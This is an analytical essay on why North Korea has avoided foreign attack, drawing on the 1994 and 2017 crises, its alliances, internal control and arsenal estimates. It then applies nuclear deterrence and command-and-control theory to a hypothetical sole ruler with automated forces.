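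Only the second of these reasons depends on the bomb, and the 1994 crisis suggests how much the others mattered without it. North Korea then had at most a couple of untested devices and no missile that could carry one to America. South Korea's president opposed a strike then too, and the artillery was already in place. Clinton had not bombed Yongbyon by the time a diplomatic way out appeared, and Trump had not attacked by the time he agreed to meet Kim in 2018. This does not prove that the arsenal was irrelevant in 2017, because Trump might have needed more deterring than Clinton. But anyone who credits the bomb with preventing war in 2017 has to explain why there was no war in 1994.

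Both crises also began with the weapons programme. The United States considered bombing North Korea in 1994 because it was about to extract plutonium, and in 2017 because its missiles were about to reach American cities. The arsenal created some of the danger that it now wards off. A ruler who never started a nuclear programme would give other countries fewer reasons to attack, though Maduro's fate shows that he could still be attacked.

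### Allies and a reluctant neighbour

China is still North Korea's ally under a defence treaty signed in 1961. Delury notes that Beijing leaves itself plenty of room to decide how to act on the treaty. He thinks Xi Jinping could put pressure on either Kim or Trump in a crisis, although it might not work. An American president planning an invasion would also have to consider that China sent troops to fight American forces in Korea in 1950. In *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026), Yong-sup Han adds that Beijing sees the North Korean arsenal as a useful counterweight to American influence. This gives China a reason to tolerate the weapons, although it once supported sanctions against them.

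North Korea's relationship with China is now unusually warm. Kim travelled to Beijing at the start of December 2026 for what *Kim Jong-un's State Visit* (Seiler, 2026) calls the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader since 1982. *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to defend their countries' sovereignty and security through close communication, and that neither country's state media mentioned the nuclear programme.

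Russia's protection is much more recent. The Soviet treaty lapsed in 1996, and Kim and Vladimir Putin signed a new one in June 2024. It requires each country to help the other if a third state invades. Han describes it as an alliance in all but name. The new treaty cannot explain North Korea's safety in 1994 or 2017, and nobody has tested what Russia would do for North Korea.

In return, Kim has sent troops to Russia and taken heavy losses. AsiaOne's *North Korea's first nuclear-powered submarine in final construction stage, Seoul says* (2026) cites a South Korean intelligence assessment that more than 6,100 of these troops had been killed or wounded since October 2024, including over 2,000 killed. About 9,000 were still guarding the border in the Kursk region.

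South Korea could obstruct an American attack more directly than either ally. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops there and would want to use South Korean bases, ports and airfields in any large war with the North. Delury contrasts South Korea with Israel, which wanted the attack on Iran and took part in it. He wonders whether 2017 might have gone differently if the hawkish Yoon Suk-yeol had been president instead of Moon Jae-in. South Korea's present government also opposes military action, and Japan does not want a war either.

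South Korea opposes an attack on the North partly because South Koreans would suffer most from the North's artillery and shorter-range nuclear missiles. Since the weapons help cause this opposition, one cannot assign each a separate share of North Korea's safety. But the artillery alone was enough to produce the opposition in 1994.

### Control at home

The regime's control over its own people also matters for foreign intervention. Byman and Lind examine how the Kims have avoided revolutions and coups, leaving aside the danger of foreign conquest. Each neighbourhood group of 30 to 50 families has an official who watches it. The state can punish a suspect's parents, cousins and children along with the suspect. It permits no independent churches, unions or student groups where an opposition could form.

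The regime uses different methods to control the elite. Byman and Lind estimate that it depends on 200 to 5,000 officers, party officials and bureaucrats, whom it rewards with good housing, imported goods and profitable posts. During the famine it protected them and let people it considered disloyal go hungry. Several security agencies spy on the elite and on one another. A Guard Command of about 50,000 men, with its own tanks and artillery, protects the leader from the regular army.

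Byman and Lind accept that there is some merit in the objection that these tools are signs of a strong regime rather than the source of its strength, since a weak government could not use them. Still, their 2010 forecast that a coup or revolution was unlikely has held up well. They worried mainly about the succession, for which Kim Jong Il had made few preparations. He died in December 2011, and his son Kim Jong Un has now ruled for 15 years.

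Such control makes foreign intervention harder. In Libya, NATO's aircraft supported rebels on the ground, but North Korea has no rebels. Byman and Lind conclude that limited bombing would probably not set off a coup or a revolt and might even strengthen the regime. An enemy would need a large invasion to overthrow it. Delury suggests that government rivalries and street protests in Iran and Venezuela may have helped make the 2026 attacks on their leaders possible. Outsiders have found no such divisions to exploit in Pyongyang.

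Nuclear weapons also help Kim at home. Byman and Lind argue that they give prestige to an army with hungry soldiers and old tanks, which makes a coup less likely. By their count, North Korea had also obtained more than $6 billion in aid since the late 1990s through what critics call nuclear extortion, and such aid frees up money to buy the elite's loyalty. A promise not to invade would replace only part of what the weapons do for North Korea's leaders, which may be why offers of security guarantees have never persuaded them to disarm.

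### The arsenal in 2026

North Korea had probably assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They think it had enough material for at least 90. SIPRI's estimate was 50 a year earlier and 30 in 2023, according to the Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). Han put the arsenal at 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026, with enough new material each year for another 7 to 18. *Nuclear Arsenal of North Korea*, a page on GlobalMilitary.net, attributes a much higher estimate of 130 to 150 to the Royal United Services Institute in London.

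The estimates differ because nobody outside North Korea can count the weapons, and international inspectors have been shut out since 2009. Analysts estimate how much plutonium and enriched uranium the country has made, then guess how much goes into each bomb and how many bombs it has assembled. The uranium estimates are especially uncertain because the centrifuges that enrich it fit inside ordinary-looking buildings, unlike the plutonium reactor, which satellites can watch. There may be enrichment plants that no outsider has found.

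An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, written by four researchers for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, gives a range of 330 to 1,860 kilograms for North Korea's highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025. At 25 kilograms each, roughly the amount inspectors treat as enough for one bomb, that would make 13 to 74 bombs, not counting any made from plutonium. A more efficient design would need less uranium per bomb, and a thermonuclear weapon might need more.

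The number of weapons matters to an attacker. If each weapon had an independent 5 percent chance of surviving a first strike, an attacker would have a 21 percent chance of destroying all of them if there were 30, 5 percent if there were 60, and under 1 percent if there were 100. On that simple assumption, North Korea has made itself much harder to disarm since 2023 just by building more weapons.

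It also has many ways to deliver a warhead, as the missiles on Kristensen and Korda's list show.

| Type of missile | Examples | Fuel | Likely targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range | Scuds, Hwasong-11 family | Liquid in the Scuds, solid in the Hwasong-11s | South Korea |
| Medium-range | Nodong, Pukguksong-2 | Liquid in the Nodong, solid in the Pukguksong-2 | Japan |
| Intermediate-range | Hwasong-12 | Liquid | American bases on Guam |
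| Intercontinental | Hwasong-15, -17, -18 and -19 | Liquid in the first two, solid in the newer two | The United States |

The move to solid fuel helps the missiles survive. Crews usually have to fuel a large liquid-fuelled missile shortly before launch, which takes time and requires a column of support vehicles that satellites may spot. A solid-fuelled missile leaves the factory already fuelled, so its mobile launcher can wait in a tunnel, then drive out and fire within minutes.

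North Korea's nuclear threat to the United States is less certain than its threat to its neighbours. Kristensen and Korda say there is no public evidence that North Korea has produced a working nuclear warhead for an intercontinental missile. It has tested such missiles on steep paths that come down near Korea, and a warhead aimed at America would have to withstand a longer and hotter re-entry than in those tests. An American president would still have to take the threat seriously. Japan and South Korea have much less reason to doubt the threat, because shorter-range missiles are easier to build and North Korea has tested them many times.

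Submarines would make the arsenal harder to destroy, but North Korea has no operational submarine-launched missile yet. It is building an 8,700-ton nuclear-powered submarine, and South Korea's intelligence agency reported on 4 December 2026 that the visible exterior was nearly finished. The agency did not know whether the vessel had a working reactor or when it would enter service. One South Korean analyst quoted by AsiaOne thinks it could be operational around mid-2027.

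Newdick (2026) points out in *North Korea's First Nuclear Submarine In Final Stage Of Construction* that completing the hull is a long way from having a dependable deterrent at sea. A single submarine spends much of its life in port for repairs, where an enemy can bomb it. Britain needs four missile submarines to keep one on patrol at all times.

The nuclear force has probably become more important to North Korea's safety as its other weapons have aged. *North Korea* (Peters, 2026), an assessment for the conservative American think tank the Heritage Foundation, describes a capable missile and nuclear force alongside a conventional military equipped with Soviet designs from the 1970s and 1980s. South Korea has meanwhile bought better aircraft, radars and precision missiles, many of them for finding and destroying the guns that threaten Seoul, so the artillery that protected the regime in 1994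 may not be enough to protect it in 2030.

### Lessons from Caracas and Tehran

North Korea's state media gives the country's "nuclear shield and sword" full credit for protecting the regime from operations like the one against Iran, according to Gulf Times' *Why North Korea's nuclear arsenal is a growing worry*. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, quotes American intelligence agencies' judgement that Kim sees the weapons as a "guarantor of regime security" and does not intend to give them up. His belief explains his behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the weapons work, because he, like anyone else, cannot observe what would have happened without them.

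Delury also thinks the arsenal matters. He expects the factors that held Trump back from war in 2017 to outweigh those now pushing towards it. Kim's ability to retaliate has improved, South Korea still opposes an attack, and wars elsewhere had stretched American forces thin when Delury wrote in March 2026. He judges it quite likely that North Korea would answer even a limited conventional strike with nuclear weapons. Of the restraints from 2017, only Trump's own caution has gone, so avoiding war now depends more on the others.

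Other experts drew a less comforting lesson for Kim. Cha Du-hyeogn of the Asan Institute, a research institute in Seoul, told The Korea Times, in *After Iran strikes, N. Korea sees decapitation threat as 'much more real'*, that North Korea's elite may be learning two conflicting things. Iran was attacked before it had built a bomb, which is a reason for North Korea to keep its own. But the speed and precision of the two operations suggest that "even with nuclear weapons, you can still be taken out" if Trump decides to do it. Go Myong-hyun, an analyst at a state-funded institute in Seoul, similarly said the United States had shown that its ability to remove leaders was "real and powerful", and that this would feel especially threatening to a regime built around protecting one man.

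Cha's second lesson goes further than the evidence. Neither Maduro nor Khamenei had nuclear weapons, so their fates cannot show whether an attacker would target a leader who has them. They do show that the United States can find and reach a well-guarded ruler. Before 2026, Kim's safety may have rested partly on doubts about whether such an operation was possible. Now that those doubts have been reduced, he has to rely more on attackers' fear of what would follow.

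A raid on Pyongyang would probably be harder than the one on Caracas. The Americans had a team inside Venezuela for months, but North Korea follows foreign visitors everywhere and forbids casual contact with them. The leader's guards alone are also the size of some national armies. But the arsenal has not kept every intruder out. Delury mentions a *New York Times* report that American forces carried out at least one covert operation inside North Korea and killed North Koreans there. The mission was in 2019, well over a decade after the first nuclear test.

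Kim may also have learned from the two events that friends are unreliable. Experts in The Korea Times noted that China and Russia gave Venezuela and Iran diplomatic support but took no concrete action. The comparison with North Korea is somewhat unfair, since both powers have defence treaties with it but had not promised to fight for Maduro or Khamenei. A cautious ruler would still notice that they were willing to let a partner fall.

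North Korea quickly condemned the attack on Iran but did not initially follow with a long campaign of threats or insults against Trump. Oh Gyeong-seob, of the Korea Institute for National Unification, told The Korea Times that Pyongyang wanted to keep some room for negotiation and feared pushing Trump towards military action. He expected Pyongyang to show that it could strike the United States from land and sea, and to keep warning that any attack on its leadership would bring immediate nuclear retaliation, which a 2022 law already provides for.

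Since then Kim has kept adding to his forces. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* describes growing production of bomb material and a restored test site ready for a seventh nuclear test. In early November he toured a shipyard and called for the most advanced warships, citing recent world events, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea's Kim vows to build 'most advanced' warships* (2026). The country is building its third large destroyer and plans to produce two surface warships a year. This buildup is not entirely a response to events in Caracas and Tehran, since Kim had announced the nuclear submarine in 2021 and the "exponential" growth of the arsenal in 2023.

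Kim has worked just as hard on his alliances. Xi visited Pyongyang in June 2026, and Kim went to Beijing in December. *North Korea draws closer to China as Russia ties deepen* (Bahk, 2026) describes Kim as looking to China for trade and political support and to Russia for military backing. His behavior suggests that he does not think 60 warheads are enough on their own. It does not prove that he doubts his deterrent, because these relationships also bring him money and technology.

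### What an automated regime would lack

Kim is a dictator, but he depends on a party, an army of more than a million and a few thousand elite families, and he has to keep managing them. *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (Oh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he replaced the head of the party department that supervises senior officials after only four months. Shortly before, South Korea had published a new North Korean constitution that demands unconditional obedience to him. A ruler with automated forces could avoid much of this work, but would also lose some of the protection Kim gets from his followers.

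Killing Kim might not end the regime. His relatives and generals would lose a great deal if it fell, and power has already passed from father to son twice. An attacker might therefore face an angry successor with the same arsenal, which makes a decapitation strike less attractive. A one-person regime would have no such successor, so its ruler would need a stronger nuclear threat than Kim's to be equally safe.

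An invader of North Korea would also face a large army and perhaps years of resistance from people raised to hate Americans. An automated regime could not count on such resistance once its machines were beaten, and people who had obeyed only because the machines forced them to might welcome the change.

Geography also protects Kim. Half of South Korea's population lives close to his guns. China shares a long border with North Korea and prefers his rule to a flood of refugees, lost nuclear weapons, and possibly American troops on the Yalu River. A similar dictator with no large foreign city near his border and no great power next door would lack both protections. Outsiders would still fear what might happen to his nuclear weapons if the regime collapsed, and they would also fear an army of machines that no one controlled. They might reluctantly tolerate him as a result, but that fear probably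 wouldn't produce an ally like the China of 1950.

The ruler could try to gain another country's protection by giving it military help, as Kim did when he sent soldiers to Russia. Drones and robots might be even better to send, since their loss would cause no grief at home. The Kims also use nuclear weapons to please their generals. A ruler without generals would have no need to do this, or to spend most of what the Kims spend on luxury goods.

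Kim also benefits from appearing to want little beyond his own survival. In November 2026 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that North Korea's nuclear ambitions differ from Iran's because Kim seeks to preserve his regime and has no plans to expand it, according to Jooheon Kim's *Rubio says Kim Jong Un wants nukes for regime survival* (2026). Foreign governments tolerate an arsenal more easily when they think its owner won't try to expand. They may doubt this of a ruler whose factories can produce a new army every year, and may accept more risk to remove him.

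## Which kinds of outside pressure can a nuclear threat stop?

A nuclear threat can probably stop an invasion meant to overthrow the ruler, and it may stop an open attempt to kill him. It is much less useful against sanctions, hacking or foreigners supplying rifles to rebels.

### Why anyone believes a suicidal threat

Under mutual assured destruction, neither side can sensibly launch a full attack, so it is not obvious how either could frighten the other into doing anything.

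Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes Thomas Schelling's way round the problem. A state can take steps that make nuclear war more likely through accident or confusion, such as moving its missiles out of their bases or fighting a small war near them, without threatening to start a nuclear war on purpose. Schelling called these "threats that leave something to chance". Two climbers roped together near a cliff edge are in a similar position. Neither would jump, but either can step closer to the edge on loose gravel, and the more frightened one will probably give way first.

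Powell compares such a crisis to an auction in which the sides bid risk instead of money. The side willing to run more risk wins, but both are in danger until one gives up, so a state that knows its opponent will outbid it does best not to bid at all. Dangerous crises therefore happen when each side is unsure which of them is more determined.

Powell's measure of determination is "resolve", the largest risk of nuclear attack that a state would run to get its way:

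resolve = (gain from winning + cost of giving in) ÷ (gain from winning + cost of a nuclear attack)

If a foreign power would gain 5 by removing a dictator, lose 1 by backing off and lose 100 in a nuclear attack, its resolve is 6 ÷ 105, or about 6 percent. If the dictator would gain 10 by winning, lose 90 by falling from power and also lose 100 in a nuclear attack, his resolve is 100 ÷ 110, or about 91 percent, so the foreign power would do better not to start a confrontation.

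Robert Jervis expected this advantage to lie with the defender. *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (d'Ambruoso 2021) summarises his argument that people usually feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, so the side protecting what it already has will run more risk than the side trying to take it. Jervis concluded that forcing change on a nuclear state should be hard and that crises should be rare.

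### When the threat is large enough

An intervener can roll the three chances it has to estimate (that the ruler can launch, that weapons get through and that he would give the order) into a single chance of retaliation, *p*. If *L* is the loss that retaliation would cause and *V* the value of intervening, the threat deters the intervener when

*p* × *L* > *V*

(This is nearly the same as Powell's formula. It leaves out a small term for the gains that a nuclear attack would wipe out.)

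A 1 percent chance of losing one million lives is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, more than twice the number of American troops who died in the Iraq war. A government that would not accept that loss to remove a dictator should leave him alone, even if it is 99 percent sure that he would not retaliate.

The result depends heavily on *L*. Powell cites a calculation by the physicist Steve Fetter that a 20-kiloton bomb, slightly larger than the one dropped on Hiroshima, would kill 40,000 people in a thinly populated city without civil defence. The chance of retaliation would then have to be 25 percent for the expected loss to reach 10,000 deaths. But governments consider more than the death toll. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote that a decision that led to even one bomb on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder".

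Milder pressure makes the ruler much less likely to order a launch, though it hardly changes his ability to launch or the weapons' chance of getting through. The figures below are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but they show how quickly the expected loss could shrink as the pressure eases.

| Pressure | Assumed chance of a nuclear reply | Expected loss if the reply would kill one million |
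|---|---|---|
| Invasion to overthrow the ruler | 30% | 300,000 |
| Strike on the ruler | 10% | 100,000 |
| Limited strikes | 1% | 10,000 |
| Blockade | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| Arming internal opponents | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Cyberattack | 0.05% | 500 |
| Sanctions | 0.01% | 100 |
| Broadcasting | 0.001% | 10 |

*V* shrinks too, because a radio station harms a regime much less than an army does. Outsiders can use a milder form of pressure only if the danger falls faster than the benefit. The danger probably does fall faster for most of this list, because a broadcast is only an annoyance and a ruler who answered it with a nuclear weapon would almost certainly die.

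### From invasion to broadcasting

A threat to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons is easy to believe. Powell argues that a small nuclear state's regime will nearly always run greater risks to stay in power than the United States will run to remove it. Even the possible loss of conquered land can raise fears of nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, report that American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Russia gave up the city of Kherson in November 2022 without using a nuclear weapon, but its army withdrew in good order and kept most of the land it had taken.

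A nuclear threat may not deter an attacker who is confident of killing the leader, because a dead ruler cannot order retaliation. If the ruler survives, he has good reason to fear a second attempt, so a nuclear threat against whoever sent the first is fairly believable. In May 2023 two small drones exploded over the Kremlin. Russia called this an attempt to kill Vladimir Putin, Ukraine denied responsibility, and Russia went on using conventional missiles. This is weak evidence of how Russia would respond to a serious attempt, because Putin was not in the building and the drones could hardly have hurt him if he had been.

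Threats to answer limited strikes with nuclear weapons are hard to believe, even when the strikes hit nuclear forces. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones smuggled in on lorries and destroyed around ten aircraft, including bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia responded with conventional weapons, although its published policy lists attacks that would undermine its nuclear forces as possible grounds for nuclear use. But Russia still had thousands of warheads. A ruler who had only 20 and lost five in one morning might well think a disarming strike had begun and fire the rest while he could.

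A blockade forces the ruler to choose between tolerating it and shooting first. Egypt closed the Gulf of Aqaba to Israeli ships in May 1967, when Israel had at most a couple of crude, undeclared nuclear devices. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, count Israel's demand that Egypt reopen the gulf as a failed threat by a nuclear-armed state. Israel then ended the blockade by winning a conventional war, which a ruler with weak forces could not do. However, a blockade gets more dangerous to the blockader with time, because a ruler who cannot get spare parts for the machines that keep him in power may eventually see it as a slow invasion.

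Outsiders who arm a ruler's internal opponents run much less risk. Goldstein and Salib describe a convention that nuclear powers neither use nor threaten nuclear weapons in proxy wars against one another, and the side with better conventional forces can generally expect to win such wars. South Africa, which secretly built six bombs, threatened five neighbouring countries with force in the 1980s for supporting African National Congress rebels. Sechser and Fuhrmann list six such threats, all of which failed. These threats are a poor test of nuclear deterrence, because the neighbours could not be sure the bombs existed and South Africa was threatening conventional raids. But under pressure from internal revolt and foreign sanctions, the white-minority government eventually negotiated an end to its rule, and it dismantled the bombs before leaving office.

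It is harder to say whether a nuclear threat can stop cyberattacks. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered the military to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014. Many of its missile tests failed, though outsiders cannot tell how many of the failures were due to sabotage rather than bad engineering. North Korea did not treat the campaign as a reason for war. A ruler with automated forces would have much more to fear, since a hacker who took over the machines would have overthrown him. But to retaliate against the attacker, he would have to know who it was. If there is a 30 percent chance that he would retaliate against a known attacker, and a 10 percent chance that he would identify the attacker, then the attacker faces a 3 percent risk of retaliation. The rest of the danger falls on whichever country he wrongly blames.

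Sanctions have gone ahead despite an explicit nuclear signal. On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Putin raised the alert level of his nuclear forces and gave Western economic measures as one of his reasons. Western governments still froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves and kept adding sanctions for years afterwards.

Even broadcasting carries some risk. In August 2015 South Korea turned on its border loudspeakers for the first time in 11 years, after landmines had maimed two of its soldiers. North Korea gave the South 48 hours to stop, declared a "quasi-state of war" and exchanged artillery fire with it. Under a deal between them, the North expressed regret for the injuries and the South switched the speakers off. South Korea turned them on again the following January, in response to the North's fourth nuclear test. The North's threat to shell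 the speakers was believable, but a threat to use nuclear weapons over them would not have been.

An outsider could also apply several of these pressures one after another, keeping each step too small to justify a nuclear reply. But ten steps that each carry a 1 percent chance of nuclear retaliation carry about a 10 percent chance together, and the later steps are probably more dangerous because the ruler has fewer ways left to protect himself. Neither side knows in advance which step would trigger retaliation.

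### Can the ruler use the weapons to get things?

Besides preventing foreign action, the ruler might use nuclear threats to win concessions, such as an end to sanctions, money or a piece of a neighbour's land. Strategists call this compellence, which means using a threat to make an opponent change or undo something. Scholars have argued bitterly about whether nuclear weapons help with it.

Sechser and Fuhrmann examined 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand without the challenger having to use force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for others. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 percent. After they adjusted for conventional strength, the stakes and other differences, nuclear and non-nuclear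 challengers did about equally well.

Sechser and Fuhrmann illustrate this with Kashmir. Using nuclear weapons to seize Kashmir would be of little use to Pakistan, because it would kill people Pakistan wants to rule and might poison the land. Pakistan could threaten to destroy New Delhi unless India handed Kashmir over, but it has lived without the territory for decades, so its survival does not depend on getting it. Few people would believe that Pakistan would accept the consequences of launching a nuclear attack over Kashmir.

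Matthew Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run more risk and wins more often. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, and in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, he reports that the side with the larger arsenal achieved its goals in 53 percent of cases and the side with the smaller arsenal in 15 percent.

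Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that the superior side won just 10 of the 20 crises, which they compared to a coin flip. Kroenig has the stronger argument here, because in their own table eight of the other ten crises had no winner and the inferior side won only two.

Their other criticisms are more damaging. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013), they point out that Kroenig turned 20 crises into 52 observations by counting a win for one side and a loss for the other as separate events. He also compared arsenals country by country. The Soviet Union got its way in the Berlin crisis of 1961 against a better-armed United States, but the crisis produced four observations in favour of his theory because the Soviet Union had more weapons than Britain or France. Kroenig replied that counting each participant is standard practice and that his result holds when he removes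 states with a nuclear-armed protector. Higgins and colleagues later found in *Survivability Not Superiority* that his result does not hold under other reasonable ways of coding and modelling the cases. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* describes a re-test by Logan, who also found that superiority was not a significant factor.

Kroenig also criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, because some of their results imply that states with weaker conventional forces make more successful threats, which he found absurd. They answered that weak states have good reasons to stand up to strong ones, such as reputation and popularity at home. That explains why threats by strong states fail but does not explain very well why threats by weak ones would succeed.

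Most of the cases in both studies involved no nuclear threat. When the United States threatened Serbia over Kosovo, for example, nobody suggested using nuclear weapons. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) looked for demands that a state had backed with a nuclear threat and found only ten since 1945. About 30 percent worked. The plausible successes they list are the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis and a Soviet threat in 1969 that got China to negotiate over the Sino-Soviet border.

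Ten cases are too few for percentages to mean much, and Downes and Glaser put more weight on how each crisis began. A government that expects a nuclear threat and enters the crisis anyway probably cares a great deal about the issue, so comparing arsenals will not predict who gives way. A government that did not see the threat coming has made no such choice and is more likely to yield to a much better-armed opponent. Japan, for example, did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb until August 1945. They make the same argument in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026).

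A one-person regime with a small arsenal can expect little from compellence under either of the main theories. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons do not help anyone extract concessions, while Kroenig argues that they help the side with more of them, which would usually be the ruler's opponent. Downes and Glaser's work allows one exception, since a ruler who revealed an arsenal nobody had suspected might frighten a non-nuclear neighbour into a concession.

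The ruler could also take what he wanted first and threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who tried to take it back. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, gives Russia's intervention in Ukraine as an example of turning a demand into a deterrent threat in this way. Automated forces would suit a quick seizure. But he would then be threatening nuclear war over land he had only just acquired, and his neighbours would have a better reason to want him gone.

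### Is one person's threat more believable?

One-person rule raises resolve partly because defeat may cost the ruler his life. He may also care less about what a nuclear attack would do to his people, especially if machines have taken over their work and he no longer needs them. Both factors raise the result of Powell's formula.

A ruler who expects to be executed if he loses is the extreme case. For him, giving in is as bad as a nuclear attack, so the top and bottom of the formula are equal and his resolve is 100 percent. He would run any risk for some chance of winning. But once his defeat is certain, retaliation gains him only revenge. A party or a nation might retaliate to protect its surviving members, but a sole ruler has no such reason, so outsiders may doubt that he would do it.

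He could try to remove the doubt by seeming reckless. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) listed four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably (as automated launch might do), stake something he would forfeit by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. Powell's model gives some support to the idea that seeming reckless helps. Powell defines a rogue state as one more willing than others to run risks, and finds that the United States is less likely to intervene against a state the more roguish it seems.

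Building a reputation for determination is dangerous. While outsiders think the ruler is weak-willed, he backs down and little happens, and once they are sure he is very determined, they leave him alone. Powell finds that the risk of nuclear war is highest between these two stages, when each side thinks it may be the tougher one.

Too much recklessness also undermines the threat, because outsiders are deterred by the extra risk that intervening brings. Suppose they see a 30 percent chance of a nuclear attack if they invade and a 2 percent chance if they don't. Invading adds 28 percentage points, or 280,000 expected deaths if an attack would kill a million people. If the ruler behaves so wildly that they put the chances at 40 and 35 percent, invading adds only 5 points, or 50,000 expected deaths. They may then decide to invade, even though he seems much more dangerous.

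Leaders who have tried to frighten an opponent by seeming capable of anything have had little success. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping to alarm Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to make peace, but little changed. Jervis observed in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* that the superpowers had not behaved like "reckless teenagers" toward each other.

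### Exile and immunity

Outsiders can get round a dictator's nuclear threat by offering him safe exile, because a ruler with somewhere safe to go has more to lose from a nuclear war than one who faces execution. In the earlier example, winning is worth 10 to the dictator and a nuclear attack is worth −100. If defeat means execution, his resolve is 100 percent. If he can retire abroad, and losing power that way is worth −20, his resolve falls to 30 ÷ 110, or about 27 percent. That is still more than the foreign power's 6 percent, so the offer would not make it safe to attack him. But it might make him willing to leave, and it gives him a reason not to fire if the regime is collapsing anyway.

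Some dictators accept offers of exile. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled to Saudi Arabia in 2011 and died there eight years later, and Bashar al-Assad left Syria for Moscow in December 2024. Others refuse, as Saddam Hussein did in March 2003 when President Bush gave him 48 hours to leave Iraq.

A ruler also has to believe the promise. Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria gave him up in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Anyone considering a similar deal will know about his case. A nuclear-armed host such as Russia could offer better protection than Nigeria did, because other states would find Russia harder to pressure.

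A deal for the ruler to leave is easier to reach in a one-person regime in one respect, because only he has to accept it. An ordinary dictator's generals and police chiefs may block his departure because they would have to face the courts without him. But a sole ruler would have to hand over his weapons and machines, and after that he could not punish anyone who broke the agreement. He might ask to keep a warhead or two as insurance, but no host country is likely to allow that.

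## Can one person command a nuclear arsenal without trusting subordinates?

A ruler can reserve the decision to launch for himself, but with present technology he needs other people to maintain and fire the weapons. They could refuse an order, sell secrets or use the weapons against him. If he trusts very few of them, an enemy may be able to prevent retaliation just by killing him or cutting his communications.

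### Always and never

Governments want their nuclear weapons to fire whenever they order it and never otherwise. Peter Feaver, the political scientist who wrote *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992), called this the always/never problem. It has no perfect solution, because most precautions against an unauthorised launch also make an authorised one less certain. If a warhead needs a code from the capital, a thief can't use it, but neither can a loyal crew once an attack has destroyed the capital.

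According to Narang (2020), researchers distinguish positive control, which means being sure that a valid order will produce a launch, from negative control, which means being sure that nothing else will. They also distinguish assertive systems, in which the political leader tightly controls the weapons, from delegative systems, in which lower-ranking officers can use them.

Subordinates can have the ability to launch nuclear weapons without having the authority. British missile submarines have no lock that needs a code from London, so Britain relies on its officers' discipline to prevent a launch without permission. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), Narang argues that every nuclear state gives its military the ability to launch at some point, whoever holds the authority. A dictator who relies on military crews can therefore choose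 only when to give them that ability.

If the ruler waits too long to hand over the weapons, the crews may not be ready when he needs them. Handing over the weapons early in a crisis is dangerous too. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that it makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side has crossed a declared red line. Precautions against a surprise attack can add to this danger. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, recall the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's 1958 warning that keeping forces on alert, spreading them out and moving them around makes a deliberate attack less likely but an unintended war more likely.

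### A dictator's reasons not to share

In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. According to *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, a book that compares nuclear and digital warfare, leaders would much prefer to avoid such pre-delegation because they cannot know exactly when or how officers will use the permission. A dictator also has reason to fear being overthrown, which Eisenhower did not, because an officer who can fire a nuclear missile can threaten to use it against him.

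Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose an attack has killed the ruler, and each officer with launch authority has a 40 percent chance of surviving, reaching the missiles and going through with the launch. The chance of retaliation is 40 percent with one officer and 92 percent with five. But suppose each officer also has a 2 percent chance every year of joining a plot against the ruler. Over ten years, the chance that at least one joins a plot is 18 percent with one officer and 64 percent with five.

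The ruler could require any two of the five to act together, so that a single traitor could do nothing. The chance of retaliation would then fall from 92 to 66 percent. (The calculation treats the officers as independent, which flatters the arrangement, because officers in a coup tend to change sides together.)

If a ruler shares launch authority with nobody, he has no officers holding that authority to fear. But retaliation then depends entirely on whether he can get an order out before the attack reaches him, and a raid like the one on Caracas is meant to leave no time for that.

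### North Korea's answer in law

Kim Jong Un has the same problem, and North Korea published part of its answer in a law adopted on 8 September 2022. The law gives him "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons as head of the State Affairs Commission, the country's top state body. It replaced a 2013 law that gave him the final decision on nuclear use as supreme commander of the army.

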